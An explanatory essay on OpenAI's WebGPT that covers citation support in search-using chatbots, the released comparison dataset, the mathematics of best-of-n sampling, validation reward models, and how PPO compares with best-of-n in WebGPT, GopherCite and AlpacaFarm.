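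*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found similar problems in ordinary use. It analyzes conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, together with controlled tests. It breaks the responses into claims and looks for support in the pages each system cited or retrieved. Between 30% and 46% of all claims had support in the citation right after them. Many of the others had support in a different citation or in a page the system had retrieved but not cited.

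At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any of these pages, and these unsupported claims scored lowest for factual accuracy. WebGPT's labelers would have excused some as common knowledge. Invented citations were rare, at 1% to 2%. The automated judges agreed with human annotators 93% of the time.

Readers who click a citation will therefore usually find a real page on the right subject, and may reasonably but wrongly assume that it confirms the claim. WebGPT made it easier to check whether a page supported a claim than many current systems do, because it showed the exact passage it relied on and its browser verified that the passage appeared on the page.

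### The public comparison dataset

The first version of the WebGPT paper, from December 2021, was published without the comparisons. In a June 2022 revision, the researchers announced the release of all 19,578 that they had marked as suitable for reward modeling by the end of the project. Each entry contains the question and, for both answers, the quoted passages, the text and a score between −1 and 1 for the strength of the labeler's preference. Other researchers can therefore use the distinction between "better" and "much better" that OpenAI ignored in its own training. Anyone who trains a reward model without the quoted passages discards the evidence that the labelers were judging.

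*Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) combines the WebGPT comparisons with other preference datasets to train a general reward model, after removing pairs with equal scores, which OpenAI had kept. *Reward Model pretrained on openai/webgpt_comparison*, posted by the user theblackcat102 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a small reward model that overfitted easily and predicted fewer than 60% of held-out comparisons correctly. The user attributed this to the model's lack of world knowledge.

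Other researchers used the comparisons to test reward models. UltraRM, the reward model introduced in *UltraFeedback* (2023), predicted 65.2% of the WebGPT comparisons correctly, against 71% to 74% on three other sets of human preferences. The paper considers WebGPT a fair test of generalization because neither UltraRM nor most of the models it was compared with had trained on the data. However, OpenAI did not divide the dataset into training and test portions, so any developer who trains on all of it can no longer use it as a test.

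WebGPT's labelers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so a reward model that matched their choices 65.2% of the time without training on them was not far behind a second labeler.

Later work often refers to the WebGPT dataset. *Llama 2* (2023) compares Meta's own preference data with WebGPT's and several other public collections, and finds that Meta's examples are longer on average and have more conversational turns. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) lists the WebGPT comparisons among its preference datasets.

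Newer tests of reward models rely less on human preferences. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct response out of four. For questions of fact, two language models check each response independently, and the benchmark includes it only if they agree on whether it is accurate. This avoids rewarding an answer for sounding convincing to a labeler, though both checkers could make the same mistake. A separate part of the benchmark covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. There, a good reward model should score every right answer above the wrong ones without strongly preferring one right answer to another. The best reward model tested averaged 84% across the benchmark.

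Malik and colleagues found that a high score on the benchmark predicted success in best-of-n sampling well. It was less reliable for PPO, where performance could drop sharply if the reward model and the policy came from different model families. WebGPT's reward models came from the same family as its policy, since each began as a copy of the behavior cloning model.

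## Sampling several answers and keeping the best one

Best-of-n has only one setting, n, the number of answers sampled. Nakano and colleagues applied it to the behavior cloning (BC) model, sampling 4, 16 or 64 answers to each question and keeping the one the reward model scored highest.

Each answer comes from a complete episode in the browser. For the question about crows, best-of-64 runs the BC model through the whole task 64 separate times. Each time, the model writes searches, opens pages and composes an answer from the passages it has quoted. With a limit of 100 browsing actions per episode, one question can take 6,400 actions. The episodes differ because the model samples its commands at random, so one may end on a page of folklore and another on an interview with a biologist who studies crows.

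The summarizer wrote all n samples from the same Reddit post, while WebGPT searches for evidence separately for each sample. The reward model's input includes the quoted passages, so answers whose searches happened to find good sources can score higher. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post on the mathematics of best-of-n, suggests that visiting many more websites may be part of why best-of-64 did so well.

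### Rejection sampling in statistics

The WebGPT paper also calls best-of-n sampling "rejection sampling," a term that usually refers to a different method. In statistics, rejection sampling uses a distribution q that is easy to sample from to draw from a target distribution p that is hard to sample from directly. It requires a constant M large enough that p(y) ≤ M·q(y) for every y. The statistician draws y from q, accepts it with probability p(y)/(M·q(y)), and otherwise discards it and draws again. The accepted draws follow p exactly.

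Best-of-n sampling draws a fixed number of answers, n, and always keeps one, without anyone specifying a target distribution. Whether a given answer is kept depends on the other n − 1.

To use the statistical method on WebGPT, one would first have to choose a target. A natural choice is the policy that maximizes the average score minus a KL penalty of strength β, the objective from the summarization project. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give its form, written here with the BC model as the starting policy:

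$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi^{\mathrm{BC}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If r_max is the highest score any answer can get, the statistical procedure accepts an answer with score r with probability exp((r − r_max)/β). At β = 1, it accepts an answer two points below the maximum about 14% of the time, regardless of what else it has drawn. Best-of-n returns that answer only if the other n − 1 all score lower. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) shows that best-of-n outputs approximately follow a distribution of this exponential form, but only under what it calls "strong assumptions".

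Best-of-n also differs in using only the order of the scores. Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which answer wins. In the exponential formula, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

### How far selection moves the policy

Best-of-n answers follow a different distribution from the BC model's, and the KL divergence between the two can be derived in a few steps from n alone.

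Let u be the share of the BC model's answers to a question that score below a given answer, so an answer better than 99% of the others has u = 0.99. If no two answers tie and no single answer is likely, a random answer's u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The probability that all n sampled answers fall below a level u is uⁿ, so the best answer's u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Choosing the best answer therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at level u by n·uⁿ⁻¹.

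The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-n returns:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step follows because the remaining integral equals −1/n. The result is 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 nats for n = 16, and 3.17 nats for n = 64.

At n = 64, roughly the top 6% of answers become more likely and the rest become less likely. No answer becomes more than 64 times as likely as before. Moving much further from the original distribution takes far more samples, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. OpenAI calculates that reaching 10 nats would take an n of about 60,000.

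The formula doesn't include the reward model, so the divergence measures how much selection has taken place but not whether it improved the answers. If the reward model gave each answer an arbitrary fixed score, best-of-64 would still move the output by 3.17 nats without improving it.

Many papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that in general it is only an upper bound on the divergence. Their example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse output with probability 1/2ⁿ, so for large n it almost always returns the better one. That output was already 50% likely, so its probability can at most double, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing as n increases.

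*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the same bound another way. Mroueh replaces the n scores with n draws from an exponential distribution, which have the same ordering, and shows that the divergence between the largest draw and a single draw is exactly log n − (n−1)/n. Converting the draws back into answers can lose information, for instance when many draws correspond to one answer. Any such loss can only reduce the divergence. The formula is exact for the answers too if every answer has its own score and the scores vary continuously.

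A language model has a finite set of possible outputs, so it can come very close to meeting these conditions but never meets them exactly. Beirami and colleagues show that if no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ. With n = 64 and no answer likelier than one in a million, the error is at most 0.008 nats. The formula was well off, even with n at about 20, when they asked a model "What is the capital of France?", where a few short replies have most of the probability. WebGPT's answers are several sentences long and depend on a random path through the web, so the figure of 3.17 nats is probably accurate for most of its questions.

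### Close to the best possible trade

The same reasoning gives the win rate, the share of comparisons in which best-of-n beats a fresh answer from the BC model. Each comparison involves n + 1 answers from the BC model: n for best-of-n to choose from and one as its opponent. If the reward model judges the comparison, best-of-n wins when the highest-scoring answer is among its n. Each answer is equally likely to score highest, so the win rate is n/(n+1). For best-of-64 this is 64/65, or about 98%.

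| n | KL divergence | Win rate by the reward model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 nats | 98% |

As with the divergence, Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n+1) is an upper bound, which ties pull down.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that no policy equally close to the BC model can win much more often than best-of-n. A policy's win rate against the BC model is the average u of its answers. The policy with the highest average u at a given divergence multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(λu), where λ sets how far the policy moves from the BC model. Best-of-n multiplies it by n·uⁿ⁻¹ instead. The two factors are nearly equal near the top of the range of u, where almost all the selected answers lie.

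At 0.64 nats, the ideal policy would win 80.4% of the time, against 80% for best-of-4. At 3.17 nats, the win rates of the ideal policy and best-of-64 differ by far less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

Beirami and colleagues use the name rewind-and-repeat for a rule that keeps sampling until an answer reaches a set score, then returns that answer. If 1 in 24 answers reaches the threshold, the output diverges from the original model by log 24, or 3.18 nats, and wins 97.9% of the time. Best-of-64 does slightly better, winning 98.5% of the time at about the same divergence. But rewind-and-repeat needs only 24 samples on average, so it is the better choice if compute matters more than staying close to the original model. Unlike best-of-n, it requires someone to know in advance what counts as a high score for each question.

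These optimality results assume that each answer is very improbable, which is reasonable for WebGPT. They also penalize only divergence, ignoring the compute needed to generate 64 answers. Finally, they define a win by the same scores used to select the answer, which assumes the reward model is always right.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) compares best-of-n with the ideal solution of the reinforcement learning problem, the policy with the highest average score at a given divergence. The two become equivalent as outputs get longer. The proof assumes that the model picks each token independently of earlier tokens and that the reward is a sum of per-token rewards. The paper presents both assumptions as simplifications, and no useful language model picks tokens independently. The result also concerns the ideal solution, which an actual PPO run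 may not reach.

Sriraman and Block allow for errors in the reward model, which they measure by how often it disagrees with the true ranking on pairs of typical answers. If this error is small, best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the best win rate that any selection method can guarantee. Huang and colleagues had earlier found best-of-n suboptimal, but they judged methods by their average true reward and measured a reward model's error by the squared difference between its scores and the true ones. Sriraman and Block argue that a true numerical reward may not exist when people only say which of two answers they prefer, and that the win rate is the more natural measure.

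Their argument is persuasive for WebGPT, because it was both trained and tested on human comparisons. It is harder to say whether its reward model was accurate enough for the guarantee to mean much, because Nakano and colleagues could check the reward model only against individual labelers' choices, which are noisy.

### Why people preferred it only 68% of the time

Human judges preferred the 175-billion-parameter best-of-64 model's answers to single answers from the same BC model 68% of the time. This is a large improvement by the project's standards, but far below 98%.

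Part of the gap arises because narrow and wide wins count equally toward the 98%, while a labeler may choose either of two answers that are nearly equal in quality. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 68% preference corresponds to a difference of about 0.75 points between the two scores.

The labelers' 73% agreement rate gives a rough idea of how much noise alone could explain. Under the simple assumptions used earlier, each labeler picks the majority's choice about 84% of the time. If the reward model always ranked answers as the majority would, the majority would prefer the best-of-64 answer in 98% of comparisons, and individual labelers would choose it in about 83%. For individual labelers to choose it in only 68%, the majority would have to prefer it in only about three quarters. The reward model's errors would then account for the drop from 98% to three quarters.

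This division is only approximate, not least because labelers may agree less often about two answers from the same model.

Choosing the highest-scoring of 64 answers makes the reward model's mistakes matter more, because it favors overrated answers as well as good ones. Suppose that half of the variance in scores came from real differences in quality and half from unrelated errors, both normally distributed. On average, the winning answer's real advantage over an average answer would then be half its advantage in score. Sampling more answers would increase both the winning answer's quality and how much it is overrated.

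When the errors are normally distributed, as they are here, a larger n still improves the chosen answer, but by less than its score increases. Real reward models can make larger mistakes on unusual answers, which can lead to the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured.

### Scoring the winner with a second reward model

Human comparisons were expensive, so Nakano and colleagues wanted to predict how people would rate best-of-n at many values of n without asking them each time. The original reward model picks the answer it scores highest, and this selection inflates the winning score, so they trained a second, "validation" reward model on a separate part of the comparison data to score the winner. If the original model overrates an answer because of some accident in its training data, the validation model will probably not overrate it for the same reason.

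The average validation score can be estimated by drawing n answers, using the original model to choose one, recording its validation score, and repeating. This is inefficient when n is 64, because each recorded score requires 64 browsing episodes.

Appendix I of the WebGPT paper describes a cheaper estimator. Draw a larger pool of N answers once, and average the result over every possible group of n answers from the pool. There is no need to go through the groups one by one. Sort the pool by the original model's score, from S₁ (lowest) to S_N (highest). The answer in position i wins a group only if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. Counting those groups gives its weight:

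$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\; R^{\mathrm{val}}(S_i)$$

Take N = 4 and n = 2. Four answers make six pairs. The lowest-ranked answer wins none of them, the next wins one, the third wins two and the top answer wins all three of its pairs. The validation scores here are invented for the example:

| Position by original score | Validation score | Pairs won | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
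| 1 (lowest) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 2/6 |
| 4 (highest) | 0.9 | 3 | 3/6 |

The estimate for best-of-2 is 0.6 × 1/6 + 0.5 × 2/6 + 0.9 × 3/6, or about 0.72. A random answer from this pool has an average validation score of 0.55. The gain of 0.17 points corresponds to a predicted human preference of about 54%. The estimate is a little lower because the two reward models disagree about the second and third answers.

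The same four answers also give estimates for the other values of n up to 4. For n = 1, each answer has a weight of 1/4, and for n = 4, the top answer has all the weight. The researchers repeated this for many questions and averaged the results.

The WebGPT researchers then compared the estimator's predictions for the 175-billion-parameter model with human judgements, and the two matched well up to n = 64. They expected the estimator to become too optimistic at larger n, because picking the best of enough answers by one reward model's score eventually exploits weaknesses that the other reward model shares. Both reward models learned from the same group of labelers. If those labelers tended to overrate answers with impressive-looking sources, both models would learn to do the same, and the validation score would not reveal the problem. Human evaluations by the same labelers would not reveal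 it either, so the good match is evidence that the estimator predicts their preferences, but doesn't show that those preferences were right.

### Choosing n

The estimator made it practical to look for a good value of n. Taking more samples and using a larger model both improve the answer, but both use more compute for each question. The compute needed to generate text is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so one answer from the 175-billion-parameter model takes about as much compute as 13 answers from the 13-billion-parameter model.

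Nakano and colleagues varied the size of the policy and the reward model together, varied n, and plotted the validation score against the compute used. They looked for combinations on the efficient frontier, where no other combination scores higher for the same compute. Three of these became the models in their main evaluations:

| Parameters | n |
|---|---|
| 760 million | 4 |
| 13 billion | 16 |
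| 175 billion | 64 |

The WebGPT paper concluded that it is generally efficient to use some best-of-n, "but not too much". For a given compute budget, sampling several answers from a smaller model is usually better than sampling one from the largest model the budget allows. Beyond some point, however, additional compute helps more if it is spent on a larger model.

If the scores for a question follow a normal distribution, the best of 4 answers is on average about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 about 1.8, and the best of 64 about 2.3. Each step takes four times as much compute and adds less than the one before. Increasing model size had a steadier, though noisy, effect, with each doubling of the policy's parameters adding about 0.09 points to its validation score.

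The largest model got the largest n partly because there was no larger GPT-3, so any further compute had to go into more samples. The choice of 64 also depends on the validation reward model, since the researchers drew the frontier from its scores instead of asking people about every combination. Whether 64 is an efficient number is a separate question from what a user would pay for 64 answers.

### How the best-of-64 system compared with people

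Nakano and colleagues compared the 175-billion-parameter best-of-64 model's answers to questions from the ELI5 test set with answers their demonstrators had written using the same browser. Labelers preferred the model's answer 56% of the time, with ties counting as half. On factual accuracy alone, the model did about as well as the demonstrators.

WebGPT would probably have lost this comparison without selection. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 56% preference for the best-of-64 answers is a lead of about 0.24 points over the demonstrators, and best-of-64 leads a single BC answer by about 0.75 points. A single BC answer should then trail the demonstrators by about half a point and win about 37% of the time. This estimate is rough because real preferences don't follow the model exactly.

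The paper calls the result human-level use of the browser. That fairly describes the answers, but the model had 64 attempts, while a demonstrator made one that took about 15 minutes.

The second test compared the model's answers with the highest-voted Reddit answer to each question. Labelers preferred the model's answers 69% of the time. The best model in earlier work by Krishna and colleagues won only 23% of comparisons with the same kind of Reddit answer, though it used much less compute than even the smallest WebGPT model.

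The new contractors who judged this test saw the model's answers without citations. Following about a page of instructions, they judged which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow, and which would be more helpful to the person who asked. The researchers wanted these judgements to be closer to those of ordinary users.

The WebGPT paper treats the 56% preference rate over the human demonstrators' answers as more meaningful than the 69% rate over Reddit answers. In the Reddit comparison, labelers had no references to help them check facts, and their short instructions make it hard to know why they preferred an answer. They could also probably tell which answer came from Reddit, because WebGPT writes in a different style even without citations. Some Reddit answers relied on links, which the labelers were told not to open, and this could have counted against those answers. People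 on ELI5 also often want an original, simple explanation instead of one they could find on the web, and many questions receive only a few careless replies. In the other comparison, the demonstrators wrote in a similar style to the model, included references, and followed instructions that closely matched the labelers' criteria.

These are good reasons to think that the first comparison measures something more clearly defined, but it has its own weakness. It used the same judging procedure that had produced the reward model's training data, a kind of overlap the 2019 summarization project had warned against. The Reddit comparison is less exposed to this problem because its judges were new and had different instructions. It is therefore a useful check on the first result, even if the 69% partly reflects careless Reddit answers.

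The first comparison could be hard to judge, as with one randomly chosen test question about why people decided that certain words were "bad". The model gave a short, general answer about taboo subjects and strong emotions, based mainly on a public radio page. The demonstrator wrote a longer answer about obscenity law and the history of particular insults, and repeated a dictionary website's claim that some racist comparisons go back "hundreds of centuries". That claim is very unlikely to be true, but a labeler checking for support would find it in the quoted passage.

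### TruthfulQA

Most ELI5 questions are sincere requests for an explanation. TruthfulQA, which Jacob Hilton had helped to create, is a set of short questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. A judge marks each answer as true or false and, separately, as informative or not. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, so a model can score highly on truth by refusing to answer.

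The best-of-64 model's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. It did better than GPT-3 on both measures, as did the two smaller WebGPT models, but worse than people. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose with model size for WebGPT but not for GPT-3.

When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 with a standard question-answering prompt predicts seven years of bad luck. With a prompt that encourages caution, it replies that it has no comment, as it does to 49% of all the questions. WebGPT answers that you might cut yourself and that people might be angry if you did it on purpose. Nakano and colleagues attribute the improvement to WebGPT's tendency to use reliable sources, which they trace to Bing's filtering and their own instructions.

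People judged WebGPT's answers, while the researchers scored GPT-3's with an automated measure. The measure agreed closely with human judgements of GPT-3's answers, but they didn't use it for WebGPT because its answers were too different from those the measure had been built for. They also cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens and then removed any unfinished sentence. This accidentally left 74 answers empty, about 3% of the total across the three models, and these counted as true but uninformative. The 75% is therefore slightly high, and the 54% may be slightly low.

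WebGPT also had a browser, demonstrations and a reward model that GPT-3 lacked, so its lead on TruthfulQA doesn't show how much choosing among 64 answers helped. The 68% preference over a single BC answer isolates the effect of that choice, because both sides used the same browser and weights. It can also be compared with the 58% that the PPO-trained model achieved against the same baseline.

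## Fine-tuning with PPO and comparing the two methods

PPO uses the reward model to train the BC model further, so that a single answer scores higher. OpenAI had used a similar procedure for summaries, where the policy gets a score as soon as it has written the summary. Browsing makes training harder because a WebGPT episode can include 100 commands before the answer, and the reward model scores only the finished answer with its quoted passages.

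### Training on whole browsing episodes

Suppose the policy is answering the question about crows. It searches, opens two pages, quotes three passages and writes an answer, which the reward model scores at 1.2. A second network, called the value function, had predicted a score of 0.8 from what the policy had done so far. Because the score was higher than predicted, PPO makes the policy more likely to use those commands and that wording again.

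A single episode isn't enough to tell whether the search, the passages or the wording led to its score. But over many episodes, useful commands appear more often in high-scoring attempts. The value function also updates its prediction during the episode, so a jump after a search suggests that the search helped.

As with summaries, PPO subtracts a KL penalty from the score, here added up over every token the policy writes in the episode:

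$$R = r_\theta(q,a) - \beta \sum_t \log\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi^{\mathrm{BC}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here q is the question, a is the answer with its passages, y_t is a token the policy generated, and s_t is the policy's input when it generated that token. The penalty applies to commands as well as to the answer, which discourages the policy from learning strange ways of browsing that happen to score highly.

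Nakano and colleagues took 90% of the training questions from ELI5 and 10% from TriviaQA, excluding any already used to train the BC model or the reward model. They limited each episode to a random number of browsing actions between 20 and 100.

The researchers' most useful change was to have the policy write 15 more answers after each browsing episode, using the same passages. The reward model scored each answer. They tried this because answering explained slightly more of the variation in scores than browsing did, despite taking far fewer steps. The extra answers roughly doubled sample efficiency, so the policy needed about half as much experience to improve by a given amount.

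The researchers stopped training early, choosing the stopping point by the reward model's score, subject to a limit on the total KL divergence from the BC model over each episode. For the largest model, people compared answers produced under a couple of different limits, and the researchers used the results to set the limits for the smaller models.

| Parameters | PPO iterations | KL divergence at the stopping point |
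|---|---|---|
| 760 million | 19 | 10.5 nats |
| 13 billion | 30 | 6.8 nats |
| 175 billion | 18 | about 12 nats |

Twelve nats is a large change compared with what best-of-n usually produces. Best-of-64 moves the output by 3.17 nats, and by the same formula best-of-n would need about 440,000 samples to reach 12. However, the change at each token can be small in a long episode. If the policy writes 1,000 tokens, 12 nats averages 0.012 nats per token.

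OpenAI averaged the weights of its final reward models over the course of training. Because of a bug, PPO used the unaveraged versions at 760 million and 13 billion parameters, while best-of-n used the averaged ones. The comparison at 175 billion parameters is therefore the cleanest.

### What 58% and 68% imply

Nakano and colleagues compared PPO and best-of-64 separately against single answers from the same 175-billion-parameter BC model. Answers from PPO were preferred 58% of the time, and those from best-of-64 were preferred 68% of the time. They don't report a direct comparison between the two methods.

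We can use the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how a direct comparison between best-of-64 and PPO would have come out. Best-of-64's 68% win rate against the BC model corresponds to a lead of 0.75 points, as calculated earlier, and PPO's 58% corresponds to a lead of log(0.58/0.42), or 0.32. Best-of-64 is therefore 0.43 points ahead of PPO, and we would expect judges to prefer its answer about 61% of the time, since σ(0.43) ≈ 0.61.

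This inference assumes that all answers can be ranked on one consistent scale of preference, but real preferences can violate that. If PPO mainly improved the writing and best-of-64 mainly improved the sources, judges might weigh writing and sources differently when comparing PPO and best-of-64 answers directly than when comparing each with a BC answer.

The methods also used very different amounts of inference-time compute, since PPO ran one browsing episode per question and best-of-64 ran 64. The result shows that 64 attempts with selection beat one attempt by a trained policy, but not that sampling is the better optimizer at equal compute.

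A rough calculation suggests that PPO training improved answers about as much as choosing the best of four samples. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 64 answers is about 2.3 standard deviations above average. Best-of-64 gained 0.75 on the logit scale, or about 0.32 per standard deviation. PPO also gained 0.32, which would correspond to one standard deviation, roughly what the best of four answers achieves. If the gain per standard deviation shrinks as n grows, fewer than four samples would match PPO.

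So a user who can generate only one answer per question should prefer the PPO model. Nakano and colleagues likewise write that reinforcement learning provides some benefit when inference-time compute is more limited. Malik and colleagues object more generally to treating best-of-n as a baseline for trained policies. They prefer to call it a way of scaling inference because it doesn't change the model's weights, though they accept that some comparisons with PPO are valid.

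### GopherCite found the same order

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was building a similar system at about the same time. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a version of the 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher that answers a question and supports the answer with a word-for-word quotation. A program sends the user's question unchanged to Google Search, and the model reads long extracts from the results instead of browsing the web itself.

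The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning on answers that human raters had approved. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 33,000 comparisons and used it to choose among samples and to train a policy. They trained the policy with advantage actor-critic (A2C), which also uses a value function but lacks PPO's limit on the size of each update. Like OpenAI, they added a KL penalty.

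For the evaluation, raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to support it. The questions came from ELI5 and from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with mostly short answers. The table gives the percentage of questions whose answer passed both tests.

| Method | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
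| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised model, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |

Reinforcement learning added about 10 points on each dataset. Choosing among 64 samples added about 30 points on Natural Questions and 22 on ELI5. WebGPT also found that best-of-n sampling helped more than reinforcement learning, with a different language model, reinforcement learning algorithm and group of raters. The gap between the methods on Natural Questions is well outside the margin of error. On ELI5 the 90% confidence intervals overlap, because the evaluation used only 121 questions.

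GopherCite makes it less likely that OpenAI's result came from a quirk in its PPO code. It doesn't show which method is better at equal compute, because it also compared the best of 64 answers with a single answer.

### AlpacaFarm found the opposite

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared PPO, best-of-n and several other methods on general instructions, such as requests to list skills or explain the Great Depression. They first fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 10,000 examples. Crowdworkers then compared pairs of the fine-tuned model's outputs for another 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained the reward model on those comparisons.

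Crowdworkers compared each method's outputs on 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. The PPO model won 55.1% of the time and best-of-1024 won 50.7%. Best-of-16 did about as well as best-of-1024, at 51%. The supervised model, which both methods started from, won 44.3%.

PPO leads best-of-1024 by 4.4 points, but each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so this one comparison is not conclusive. Still, even a tie would be very different from WebGPT's result, because best-of-1024 drew 1,024 samples for every one the PPO model wrote.

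Dubois and colleagues compared every method with Davinci003, while OpenAI used the BC model as its baseline. The two projects' results can be compared by using the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how often each method would beat its own starting point. The AlpacaFarm figures in this table are such estimates, and the WebGPT figures are measurements.

| Project | Preference for PPO over the starting model | Preference for best-of-n over the starting model |
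|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 68% (n = 64) |
| AlpacaFarm | about 61% | about 57% (n = 16), 56% (n = 1024) |

PPO helped by a similar amount in WebGPT and AlpacaFarm, but best-of-n helped much less in AlpacaFarm. Explaining the difference between their results therefore mostly requires explaining why best-of-n worked so well for WebGPT.

The quality of the reward model is one likely reason. WebGPT's labelers spent about 10 minutes on each comparison, while AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers were told to expect about a minute. OpenAI also trained a far larger reward model on more comparisons. When n is large, the samples are more likely to include an answer that an inaccurate reward model badly overrates.

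One of AlpacaFarm's experiments supports this. Dubois and colleagues replaced the human comparisons with judgements from OpenAI's GPT-4, using a single fixed prompt. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority about as often as an individual person did, but it was much more consistent. When GPT-4 both supplied the training comparisons and judged the results, best-of-1024 did much better than PPO. Which method does better can thus depend on how noisy the comparisons are. Since the experiment changed the training data and the judge together, it doesn't show how much each contributed. In further tests of best-of-n with simulated labelers, drawing more samples kept improving the results when the labels had no random errors, which suggests that the training data mattered.

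Noise does not fully explain the result, because PPO learned from the same reward model and best-of-16 still trailed PPO despite optimizing much less hard than best-of-1024. Length may have contributed, since crowdworkers preferred the longer of two outputs 62% of the time. Outputs averaged 278 characters for the supervised model, about 565 for best-of-16, and between 620 and 690 for the PPO model at the stages of training where it did best. But best-of-128 outputs were about as long as PPO's, and no version of best-of-n won more than 51% of its comparisons.

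### More attempts

Nakano and colleagues offer four possible reasons why best-of-64 did better than PPO. The simplest is that best-of-64 uses more inference-time compute by making many attempts.

The extra samples must account for much of best-of-n's advantage over PPO, since best-of-1 is just the BC model, which lost to PPO. The PPO model was ahead when each model gave one answer, but the two were about level when each answer was chosen from 64 samples.

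To find out how much the attempts are worth, researchers could have judges compare single PPO answers with best-of-n answers from the BC model, raising n from 2 to 4, 8 and so on until neither side wins more often. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) ran this kind of experiment on image generation and called the break-even n the exchange rate. Bhatnagar compared the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version trained by reinforcement learning to draw the right objects in the right places. Bhatnagar fixed the main test before generating any test images, including the number of samples, 16, and the model that would pick among them.

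On 398 prompts, best-of-16 was correct 9.3 percentage points less often than a single image from the trained model, counting an image as correct only if two automatic judges both approved it. Two human checks found smaller gaps of 5.5 and 6.5 points. Best-of-16 roughly matched the trained model on the four fifths of prompts that didn't specify where objects should be. It did much worse on the rest, which asked for a position, such as one object to the left of another. For these, a person looking through eight images from the original model found a correct one for only 52% of prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%.

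The results don't carry over to WebGPT, which writes text and learned from human preferences, but they illustrate when extra attempts are a good substitute for training. Selection works if the starting model already succeeds now and then, and does little otherwise. WebGPT's 175-billion-parameter BC model, trained on careful demonstrations, probably wrote a good answer fairly often. AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter model may have done so less often, which would help explain why selection helped less there.

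Bhatnagar's automatic judges also gave different results. The judge that resembled the training reward measured a larger gap than people did, and the judge that resembled the model picking the images measured no gap. Bhatnagar concludes that people should check the selected images. WebGPT's comparison meets this standard because people judged both methods.

Another way to isolate the effect is to limit both methods to a single sample when the model answers. Researchers can instead sample many answers during training and fine-tune the model on the good ones. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) makes this comparison with a 4-billion-parameter language model on a synthetic counting task. Its reinforcement learning method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. Both methods used the same training prompts and the same program to check answers.

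GRPO beat fine-tuning on selected samples by 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points, depending on the set of prompts. Repeating the cycle of sampling and fine-tuning three times closed only 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can be the stronger method when each method gets a single attempt. However, the comparison covers one task and one model, and its reward came from a program that checks a count, which makes far fewer mistakes than a reward model trained on human opinions.

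### Choosing a search with hindsight

The web is unpredictable, and a policy has to choose a search before the results are available, whereas best-of-64 can try many searches and evaluate them afterwards.

If every promising search had a 50% chance of leading to a good page, training could not raise the chance for a single search any higher. Four independent searches would find at least one good page about 94% of the time, and the reward model would only have to give the highest score to an answer that used one. This would give best-of-n an advantage on WebGPT's task that it didn't have on summaries.

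The advantage is smaller than the example suggests, because the policy can also use some hindsight within a single episode. If a page is poor, it can go back and open another, and PPO can teach it to do so. But the browser has no command for discarding a quoted passage, and quoted passages count toward a limit, so recovering from a bad start is harder than replacing the episode with a new one.

OpenAI found that answering explained slightly more of the variation in scores than browsing did, which suggests that luck in browsing can't account for most of the benefit of selection. It may still account for a good deal, since browsing explained almost as much of the variation. However, some of the variation from browsing comes from the policy's own random choices of command, which training could improve.

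GopherCite gained up to 30 points from selection, although its model did not choose any searches. Its 64 samples drew on different search results, with each sample reading a single page, so the reward model could still favor an answer that happened to come from a good source. AlpacaFarm used no outside documents, and best-of-n lost to PPO. These results fit the hindsight explanation, but the two projects differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence.

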